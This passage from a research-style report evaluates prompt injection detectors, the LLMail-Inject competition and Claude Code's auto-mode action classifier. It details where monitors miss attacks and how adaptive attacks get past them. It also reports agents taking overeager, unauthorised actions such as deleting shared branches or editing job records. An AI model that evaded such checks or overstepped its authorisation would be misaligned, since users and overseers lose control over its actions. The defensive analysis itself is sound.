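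Newer models do better, although some still flag more sentences when there are more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, a guard model, flagged two of 113 NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 12 of 113 with three. Qwen3Guard's count rose from zero to four. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none. NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would also get a perfect score.

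### A different winner on each test set

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several kinds of detector on the same 694 prompts and tested them on three unfamiliar datasets, one of which combined NotInject with real injections from another source. They compared the detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless text.

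RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, scored 0.954 on new prompts from the training sources. All detectors scored much lower on unfamiliar data, and the best detector differed from test to test. DeBERTa, another fine-tuned model, was best at separating harmful requests from ordinary instructions, scoring 0.753. An embedding detector combined with hand-written rules scored highest on Qualifire, a larger set of injections, with 0.730.

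The simplest detector, which only learns weights for single words and pairs of words, had the best score (0.808) on the mixture with NotInject. It had scored only 0.595 on prompts from its own training sources, so the higher score is probably due more to the test set's vocabulary than to general ability. When Akinrele and Gowda gave it extra signals for typical attack phrases, its score fell to 0.621, and its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 23.2% to 1.1%. The extra signals probably lowered performance so much because NotInject puts attack vocabulary into harmless sentences.

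Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI v2. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 33.3% of the attacks in Qualifire, more than the other detectors in that comparison, but only 0.3% of those in the mixture with NotInject. The detectors trained for the study had a very small training set, so their scores may understate what larger detectors can do. This doesn't apply to LLM Guard, which was used as released.

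Changing the topic of the attacks can change which detector performs best. Heimann and colleagues rewrote their attacks to concern confidentiality instead of service guarantees and inserted them into the same private contracts. PIGuard's AUC rose from 0.700 to 0.884, which moved it into first place. ProtectAI v2's rose from 0.369 to 0.765, and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

### Thresholds and confidence after a change of source

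In practice, a company sets a detector's threshold using the data it has and keeps that threshold as the incoming text changes. Biswas simulated this by setting each of three detectors to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset's collection, then applying the same thresholds to other datasets. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
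|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections from the deepset collection | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmful content injected into documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Injected instructions that only change the form or language of the output | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

All three detectors handled jailbreaks well but did badly on instructions that redirect a model without mentioning anything harmful. Biswas also ran the injected documents through two small Qwen models to see which attacks worked. Only about two in five of the missed attacks succeeded, roughly the same share as among all the injected attacks. But of the attacks that succeeded, ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed between 53% and 68%.

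A different threshold would not have fixed ProtectAI v2. It scored harmless documents so high that a threshold with 1% false positives on them missed at least 98% of the injected attacks. A prompted Qwen model, by contrast, missed 80.5% of the instructions in the last row because its threshold was too high. Its AUC on them was 0.909, so it ranked most of them above harmless text.

Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed attacks, by averaging one minus the score over the missed attacks. A value near 1 means that the detector rated those attacks as almost certainly harmless. The value was at least 0.99 in every case with enough misses to measure. Biswas acknowledges that this is partly because of the low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, since a missed attack must score below the threshold. But the missed attacks scored well below it, with averages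 of roughly 0.001 to 0.007.

A standard calibration check can miss this. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are attacks. On a test of injected harmful content with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.062, only slightly better than the error of about 0.07 that a detector would get by scoring every item zero. Measured on the attacks alone, its error was 0.907. Its scores could not be used as probabilities, although the very low threshold let it catch 78% of these attacks.

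Confident misses are a particular problem for cascades that pass on only uncertain cases, such as the one for Gemini that sends inputs scoring between two thresholds to a language model. An attack that scores 0.001 falls below the lower threshold, so it never reaches the language model. Lowering that threshold enough to include the attack would also send through much of the harmless text, and the cascade would lose most of its saving in language model calls.

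## LLMail-Inject: an email assistant attacked in two rounds

Fomin and Biswas tested detectors on fixed collections of attacks, whereas participants in LLMail-Inject, a public competition that began in December 2024, could rewrite an email and send it again. Researchers from Microsoft, ETH Zurich and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria built a simulated email assistant, protected it with several known defences and offered prizes for getting past them. The paper on the results, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), covers 208,095 unique attacks from 839 participants over two rounds.

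### The assistant and its defences

Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes a scenario in which the participant plays a stranger who emails a user of the assistant. The user then asks the assistant for something harmless, such as a summary of the latest emails about a project. Software retrieves emails from the user's inbox, perhaps including the stranger's, and adds them to the model's context. The model has a tool called send_email, and an attack succeeds if the model calls it in the way the organisers specified, even though the user never asked it to send anything.

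The first round used three detectors and one defence of another kind, which Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists:

- Prompt Shields, a trained detector that reads the text of the email
- TaskTracker, a trained detector that reads a language model's internal activations for signs that the email has changed the model's task
- a language model prompted to act as a judge
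- Spotlighting, which marks retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and never flags anything

A fifth option combined all four. Each level of the competition used one of these options, one scenario and either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini as the model. The scenarios differed in how many emails the model read, where the attacker's email appeared among them and whether the software always retrieved it.

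Participants knew which defence they faced, so they could adapt to it, but they couldn't read the assistant's answers. The grand prize winner, who solved 36 levels alone, pointed out that a real attacker would first test on their own account. In that respect the competition was harder than a real attack. A team from the security company Trend Micro also solved 36 levels and said its experience building injection detectors had helped in the early stages.

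### Flagged emails triggered more tool calls

The first round drew about 371,000 submissions. The organisers' system recorded whether the model called the tool even when a defence had flagged the email, which makes it possible to compare the two groups:

| First-round submissions | Number | Led to a tool call | Call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and not flagged | 180,000 | 7,200 | 4% |
| Flagged | 183,000 | 34,000 | 19% |

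The remaining 8,000 or so belong to neither group, presumably because the assistant never retrieved the email. Of the 7,200 unflagged calls, about 3,000 were correct in every detail, which is one full success for every 124 submissions. A capable attacker may need far fewer attempts, since this average includes every failed experiment by 224 teams of very different skill, and teams could keep submitting after solving a level.

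The defences flagged about half of the submissions, but these accounted for 83% of the tool calls (34,000 of 41,200), so a flagged email was between four and five times as likely to trigger the tool call as an unflagged one. One plausible reason is that the wording that works best on the model also tends to be easier to detect, so a participant who tones it down to get past the detector ends up with a weaker attack. Detectors would then help both by stopping strong attacks and by making attackers settle for weaker ones. Recall over all submissions would not measure the second effect.

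Biswas, by contrast, found that the attacks detectors missed succeeded about as often as injected attacks in general. But nobody had rewritten those attacks to avoid detection, so the two results are compatible with the idea that such rewriting makes attacks less likely to succeed.

The competition's figures have other possible explanations. Spotlighting can't flag an email, so every retrieved submission on its levels counts as undetected. If Spotlighting also made the model less likely to follow injected instructions, it would have lowered the call rate in the first row without a detector. Comparing only levels with a detector would remove this problem. Some unflagged emails were probably harmless tests or clumsy attempts that had little effect on either the detector or the model. TaskTracker also looks for signs that an email has redirected a model, so by design it should flag effective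 attacks more often. The gap between 4% and 19% is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much weaker an attack becomes when its author rewrites it.

### The Conformal Blocklist

The organisers opened a second round in March 2025 with stronger defences. They now had a large collection of successful attacks and used it to build a blocklist that would also recognise paraphrases. *LLMail-Inject* calls the method a Conformal Blocklist, after conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. In outline, it works like this:

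1. Take a sentence *s* from a known attack.
2. Have a paraphraser rewrite the sentence *n* times.
3. Measure the distance between *s* and each paraphrase, for instance between their embeddings.
4. Choose a tolerated miss rate *α* and sort the distances. The threshold *τ* for this sentence is the *k*-th smallest distance, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
5. Repeat for every sentence on the list, so that each has its own threshold.
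6. Flag a new email if one of its sentences lies within the threshold of a listed sentence.

A separate threshold makes sense because a short command may have only a few close rewordings, while a long sentence can change a lot and still keep its meaning.

The guarantee applies to one listed sentence and one new paraphrase *p*:

probability that distance(*s*, *p*) ≤ *τ* is at least 1 − *α*

It holds if *p* is exchangeable with the *n* paraphrases used to set the threshold, which means that their order carries no information. A further output from the same paraphraser, prompted in the same way, meets this condition. (The inequality printed in the paper appears to run the wrong way, so the version here follows the standard result.)

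If the paraphraser writes 19 versions and *α* is 0.05, then *k* is 19 and the threshold is the largest of the 19 distances. A twentieth paraphrase from the same source is no more likely than any of the others to be the farthest from the original, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of falling outside the threshold.

This probability is an average over repeated calibrations. The 19 paraphrases of a sentence may all happen to be close to it, which makes its threshold too tight. With 19 paraphrases, about 14% of thresholds would catch less than 90% of new paraphrases. Using more paraphrases reduces this variation.

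The 95% guarantee covers only paraphrases from the model used to set the threshold. If someone rewords an attack by hand or with a different model, the blocklist may still catch it, but the guarantee doesn't apply. As with any embedding detector, an attack based on a new technique may have no sentence near any on the list, and the blocklist could miss every such attack without violating its guarantee.

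Repeated attempts weaken the protection even against the original paraphraser. If exactly 5% of its outputs escape detection at a given threshold, someone who submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the detector. That paraphrase would still have to work on the model. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, which depend on how similar ordinary sentences are to the listed ones. Developers have to measure false alarms separately on legitimate email.

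### Recall in the two rounds

The first version of the text classifier caught 60.4% of attacks in the first round and 42.5% in the second. The model judge's recall fell less, from 99.4% to 96.5%, but its miss rate rose almost sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.5%, while the classifier's rose by less than half, from 39.6% to 57.5%. An assistant that relied on the judge alone would still have let through far fewer attacks in either round than one that relied on the classifier alone.

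Both classifier figures are for version 1, so its decline can't be due to an update. The judge's two figures are harder to compare because the organisers revised its prompt between the rounds.

They also changed much else. Microsoft lists the new blocklist, input sanitisation, a newer version of Prompt Shields, a TaskTracker built on newer language models, and a different system prompt and user query that encouraged the model to ignore instructions in emails. The second round also reused only two of the earlier scenarios, and its participants could use what people had learned in the first. Comparing the rounds therefore cannot isolate the effect of the blocklist or any other single change. The fall in recall does show that scores from one set of attackers can be out of date a few months later.

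### Two detectors on the same attacks

For the case where both components could block a call, the refund example assumed that their errors were independent. In *LLMail-Inject*, the first version of the text classifier and a TaskTracker that reads Phi-3's activations caught 89.0% of the attacks between them. They would have caught 90.5% if their misses had been independent.

Attacks got past both detectors 11.0% of the time, rather than the 9.5% that independence predicts. That difference, 0.015, is the covariance in the formula for two dependent tests. The dependence is mild compared with that of Yang's two judges, which jointly missed nearly five times as many actions as independence would predict. Like the probe and the separate classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a text classifier and TaskTracker examine different things, which may explain why they share few misses.

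Even a measured overlap may change once attackers adapt. Most levels of the competition had only one defence, so most participants weren't looking for an email that would get past this pair. Attackers who face both detectors can keep revising an email until both miss it, as they missed 11% of the recorded attacks. The pair's 89.0% recall on those attacks is probably higher than its recall against people trying to beat both.

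### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against attackers who concentrate on one defence and have plenty of computing power. Three of the defences relied on carefully written prompts, three on training the model against known attacks, four on separate detectors and two on information kept secret from the attacker. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but these adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

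The attacks came from automated optimisation and from a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated optimisation used the results of earlier attempts to improve each attack. When the target was a detector, those results included its confidence score as well as its verdict. The table gives results for the four detectors on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

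| Detector | Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
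| ProtectAI v2 | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a detector, but the adaptive attack succeeded in roughly half to four-fifths of cases. A developer who tested only the fixed attack would conclude that all five set-ups were safe and have no basis for choosing between them.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with Gemini it cut the share of legitimate tasks completed by nearly half. The detectors raised the median number of attempts before a first success from 13 to between 21 and 46. This somewhat understates the effort, because the median leaves out cases where the search stopped unsuccessfully after 800 attempts. A few dozen more attempts matter little to an automated attacker who can test on a copy of the system, but they matter more to someone who has to send each one to a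 real inbox, where a person may notice.

People did better than the automated search. Of the 29 scenarios that both tried, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people made separate attempts and the search had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search.

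The competition's success rates per submission are hard to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded in the challenge that used Prompt Guard and 9.3% in the one that didn't. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. Different people may have entered the two challenges, or participants may have reused in one what had worked in the other. The call rates in the first round of LLMail-Inject are also hard to interpret, because participants decided what to submit and how often.

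Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks got past combinations of detectors. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

### What a fixed test set can establish

*The Attacker Moves Second* argues against static test sets for two reasons. First, public collections of attacks are small, and developers use them, or attacks much like them, when they build a defence, so a good score may mean that the defence has learned the collection. Second, a system that has learned the common cases too closely still handles those cases well, which is useful in most applications of machine learning but much less so in security, where an attacker can avoid those cases.

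The second part would hold even if developers kept the test set secret. Possible attacks have no natural boundary, and attackers choose new ones in response to the defence, so a random sample of past attacks can't represent future ones in the way that a random sample of last year's invoices might represent next year's. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test deals only with the first problem, because the attacks in the omitted dataset still weren't chosen in response to the detector.

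Later work supports the general conclusion, though the gaps are smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against some of the defences that scored best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing such defences, found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often against nearly all of them, and that defences which worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

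An adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so its success rate is a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues accept this for their own attacks. In their view, a test can show that a defence is broken but can never prove that it is robust.

Careful procedure makes adaptive tests easier to compare. The adaptive version of *BrowseSafe++* defines success before the first attempt and resets the test environment to the same state before each new attempt. It also requires the attack generator to try different strategies, because repeatedly revising one attack tends to produce close variants. Shire and Kim state that *PIDS-Bench* is static, meaning that its attacker gets no feedback from the detector and doesn't adapt. A static benchmark can still expose a weak detector, since a detector that misses known attacks is unlikely to stop new ones.

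The LLMail-Inject attacks became a fixed collection once the competition ended. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) replayed 22,899 of them against an agent running gpt-5-mini with no defences, and 649 succeeded (2.8%). The paper compares this with roughly 2% for GPT-4o-mini with the combined defences in the original competition, and concludes that the newer model without defences matches the older one with them. But the participants had written their emails for Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini. When Nasr and colleagues let attacks adapt to GPT-5 Mini, also without defences, 75% succeeded. The tasks were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a 2.8% success rate for old attacks is clearly weak evidence of how the model would do against new ones.

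Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see the detector's confidence score, which someone who emails a stranger's assistant doesn't normally see. The participants in LLMail-Inject had less information. Nasr and colleagues chose a stronger attacker because they wanted to know whether a defence can be beaten at all, and because security research conventionally assumes a well-informed attacker with ample resources. This is the right standard for a detector that is the only barrier to a serious loss. A company that wants to know how many mass-mailed attacks a filter will stop next month may learn more from a recent sample of real attacks than from a worst case.

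### What a recipient rule would have stopped

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. They reasoned that the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios, because the injected text can't affect the plan. Rewording the injected text doesn't help an attacker get past a rule that restricts an email's recipients either. LLMail-Inject had no such rule, but we can infer from the competition's design what effect it would have had.

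Suppose code had allowed send_email calls only to a fixed list of approved addresses that did not include the attackers' address. This rule would have stopped all of the roughly 3,000 fully successful attacks in the first round, because each had to send an email to that address. Even with the detectors switched off, it would also have stopped any of the 34,000 calls from flagged emails that named the same recipient. It would probably have stopped most of the other 4,200 unflagged calls too, except where the model had addressed the email to someone on the list by mistake.

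The cost is harder to infer. No user in the competition asks the assistant to send an email, so the rule would have blocked no legitimate mail there, and neither would a complete ban on sending. Outside the competition, the cost depends on which addresses the rule allows:

| Rule on the recipient | Attacks it would miss (inferred) | Legitimate mail it would block (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Must belong to the user's organisation | Those that use a colleague's address | All mail to customers, suppliers and other outsiders |
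| Must have written to the user before | Those that use the address the attacker wrote from | First contact with anyone new |
| Must appear in the user's request | Those that change only the content | Mail to an address that the assistant has to find in an email |

The simulated inboxes contain mail from outside senders, so the first rule would block a reply to any of them. If 30% of the emails a user asked the assistant to send went to outsiders, the rule would block 30% of legitimate mail, far more than the 11.2% of harmless items that Corll's linear classifier flagged. ROPE and Sapien, two systems that apply rules to the parameters of tool calls, also require a choice of which recipients to allow.

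The second rule fails in the situation that the competition simulates, where the attacker has already sent the user an email. The third rule is the strictest about provenance, but it still allows the assistant to email a named colleague, and an injection could change the content of that email. The injection could also distort the summary that the user asked for, without any tool call. LLMail-Inject didn't count such outcomes as successes, so its results don't measure how often they would happen.

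Some tasks require the assistant to act on what a stranger writes. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes an agent that schedules a meeting by exchanging emails with another person. The agent needs information from the replies, which contain the times when that person is free. The paper's design gives the thread to a separate model that can return only a list of meeting times. The agent that continues the exchange and updates the calendar uses this list and never reads the thread. A recipient rule fits this task well because the user named the other person at the start, but only the list of times limits what the thread can pass on to the agent.

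*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* shows why the type of the returned value matters. One of its defences made the model convert each email into a structured summary, and code checked the format. Of the 649 attacks that had worked on the undefended agent, 92 still succeeded, because the summary contained free-text fields and the same agent could call send_email. Separating the agent that read the emails from the one that could send them, alone, reduced the number to about two. With both measures, none of the replayed attacks succeeded, though nobody had adapted them to the new design.

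## Claude Code auto mode: an input probe, fixed rules and an action classifier

The assistant in LLMail-Inject had one harmful tool, so a single rule on recipients would have stopped every successful attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run almost any command on a developer's computer, and nobody can write a parameter rule for each one. It originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a language model classifier handles most approvals instead.

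Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which Claude tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one example from the company's incident log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches. The classifier should also block a harmful action that results from prompt injection, since it evaluates the action regardless of its cause.

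### One task, from a source file to a force push

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and then clean up the pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before it joins the shared code. Auto mode handles the steps of this task differently:

1. Claude reads the project's files, including documentation from an outside library. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, so the read goes ahead. A probe (here, a detector for prompt injection) then scans the text before it enters Claude's context. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning, and the text still arrives.
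2. Claude edits a source file in the project folder. Another fixed rule allows this without calling the classifier. This saves time, and the developer can review the edit later through version control.
3. Claude proposes a force push, a command that overwrites the branch's history on the shared server. No fixed rule allows it, so it goes to the classifier. The first stage answers yes or no to blocking, with a single token and instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the command runs.
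4. If the answer is yes, the second stage receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and makes the final decision.
5. If the second stage also blocks the command, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to finish. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the software turns to the developer.

The probe only adds a warning, so its false alarms do little harm. Unlike the set-up in *RAISED*, the probe leaves Claude with the documentation it needs. But a correct detection helps only if the warning makes Claude less likely to follow the planted instruction, and Anthropic's engineering account doesn't include a figure for that effect.

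An attack that the probe detects can still succeed if Claude follows the attacker's instruction anyway and the classifier allows the resulting action, whereas in the refund example an attack failed if either component caught it. Anthropic therefore slightly overstates the probe's role when it argues that the probe and the classifier reinforce each other because an attack has to get past both.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes Claude's own text so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where injected instructions would normally appear. This reduces the danger Corll described, that a detector which follows instructions can be influenced by the text it inspects. However, it also prevents the classifier from seeing where Claude got its information. If Claude tries to cancel a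 job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the name in a search or made it up.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when the input included Claude's text and the tool results. Given only tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had clearly asked for.

### Fixed rules decide what the classifier sees

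In the trigger arrangement for refunds, a detector selected the calls that an exact check would examine. Auto mode reverses the order, using fixed rules to select the actions that the classifier evaluates. In both arrangements, the second component can't catch problems in anything the first doesn't send to it.

The rule for edits can determine exactly whether a file is in the project folder, but a file's location is only a rough guide to whether editing it is harmless. Every harmful edit inside the folder therefore skips the classifier.

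A developer's own settings can let more actions skip the classifier. For example, a developer may have allowed all Python scripts, which can do nearly anything. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that it identifies as permission to run arbitrary code, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that any list of such broad rules will be incomplete, and its configuration guide warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through. An optional setting now suspends all of a user's allow rules for shell commands, so each of those commands has to wait for the classifier.

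### Fewer false alarms and more misses

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two stages together. The last column follows from the other two.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | Flagged items that the second stage cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 95% |
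| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% |

The second stage receives only flagged actions, so it can only confirm or clear a flag. It reduces false alarms by clearing harmless actions, but recall falls if it also clears dangerous ones. In the cascade on contracts, the second model cleared no real attacks, so recall stayed the same.

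Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the first stage alone would interrupt people too often. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 false denials after about 235 harmless actions on average, at which point the software would go back to asking the developer for approval. At 0.4%, this would take about 5,000 actions. A single false denial does little harm because Claude usually finds another way to do the task.

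The 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 overeager actions. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be anywhere from around half to nearly twice the published one. The 6.6% may be an average over several runs, since no whole number out of 52 gives that percentage. By design, the second stage can't reduce misses, but the estimate of how many it adds is based on only five or six actions.

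The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The synthetic set gives a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it covers only generated attempts to leak data.

### Consent that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that a command would overwrite history or delete something, but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had written "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention a force push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed its benefits.

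A parameter limit can't separate a force push the developer asked for from one they didn't, because the tool call is identical whether they wrote "force-push this branch" or only asked for a tidy pull request. Code that checks only the call can block every force push or ask about every one. By contrast, a refund of 80 is within its limit whatever the customer wrote. A provenance rule could require the branch name to appear in the user's request. That would help prevent pushes to the wrong branch, but a developer who names a branch hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite it.

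*Ajar* (2026), which measures how much room defences leave for unnecessary actions, shows that auto mode's verdict depends heavily on the user's words. The researchers instructed the agent to propose particular calls. Auto mode denied some of these calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is the right way to treat a genuine request, but it offers little protection to a user who unknowingly asks for something harmful.

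Anthropic has since made the standard for consent more explicit. According to its *Permission modes* documentation page, an approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name the branch. Users can also set boundaries. If a developer writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes it would otherwise allow.

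These boundaries exist only in the conversation, and the classifier rereads them at each check. When the software condenses a long conversation, it may drop the message that set the boundary. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which code applies before the classifier sees the action. Like any phrase list, a deny rule that matches the text of a command can miss the same command written another way. A rule that denies a whole tool doesn't have this problem.

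Auto mode's "hard deny" rules are written in ordinary language, and the classifier decides whether an action falls under them, so they are not deterministic checks. The built-in rule forbids sending data to outsiders. According to Anthropic, a user's consent can't override a hard deny rule, but it can override a "soft deny" rule if the user describes the exact action. With a hard deny rule, the classifier therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which was the source of most of the examined misses, but it can still misjudge what a command does.

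### A stress test on ambiguous requests

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this case with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, remove old files or delete branches. The requests vary in how precisely they identify the target, how much an action could affect and whether a production system is involved. For each request, the researchers listed what the agent was allowed to change.

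Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out or attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The published rates imply these counts:

| Route | Unauthorised actions | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits in the project, never sent to the classifier | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Actions judged by the classifier | 91 | 27 | 64 |
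| Total | 142 | 27 | 115 |

The edits matter because the test environment kept its records in project files. When the usual command for cancelling a job or removing a stored file wasn't available, Claude often edited the record directly, and the fixed rule allowed it. Claude was using the tool it had available, not trying to evade the classifier.

Even a perfect classifier would have missed the 51 edits that were not sent to it, which made up 36% of the unauthorised actions. Sending all the edits to the existing classifier would not have solved the problem, because it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. For requests about production systems, auto mode became stricter without becoming much more accurate. Its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, and it still missed 74.7% of the unauthorised actions.

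Ji and colleagues also noticed that the classifier rarely flagged the deletion of a single unauthorised branch but more often flagged the deletion of several at once. They suggest that it responds to how broad an action looks instead of checking whether the user authorised that particular target. This explanation is tentative because the mix of tasks differed between narrow and broad requests, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding about consent.

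The 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible because they measure misses on different kinds of actions. AmPermBench uses requests designed to leave the limits of permission unclear, and it counts any change outside the authorised list, including small ones. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work and were alarming enough for someone to object. Ji and colleagues describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but only the 0.4% false positive rate comes from a general sample of traffic. Neither miss rate shows how often auto mode lets an unauthorised action through in normal use, which also depends on how often Claude attempts one.

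The benchmark covers only one model, four kinds of simulated task and one run per request. A language model judged the actions, though its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 50. Sending an edit to the classifier would matter more in a project whose files control servers than in one whose files contain only source code.

### Compared with human approval

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people to support the decision. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in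 a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In the study, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had rejected only six of those. A person who reviewed everything auto mode allowed would therefore have caught about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed, an even smaller share than the testers caught overall.

These testers worked in a study environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, which probably made consent easier to judge than in Anthropic's 52 cases. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review actions that make sensitive changes to production systems.

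### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average, or two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The same test better shows what a reviewer can add when the model is more vulnerable. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review.

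Running each of the 72 scenarios ten times shows whether an attack works occasionally, but it doesn't produce 720 independent attacks. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, zero successes would still be compatible with attacks working in about 4% of such scenarios. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and weren't adapted to the models in the test, unlike those in Nasr and colleagues' experiments.

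Soon afterwards, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had found a working attack outside the tested set and that Anthropic considered the behaviour to be as designed. Willison had already called for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

A test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, comes closer to measuring the classifier itself. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and its surroundings. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

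This is better evidence of generalisation than factwash had for its forty added terms, although Apollo produced both sets, so they may resemble each other. The classifier may have generalised because Anthropic gave it facts it had lacked, such as whether a repository is public, which are relevant to many attacks however they are worded. Anthropic says the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that rate includes the attacks that guided the improvements, so 7% is probably somewhat too low.

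### Changes since August

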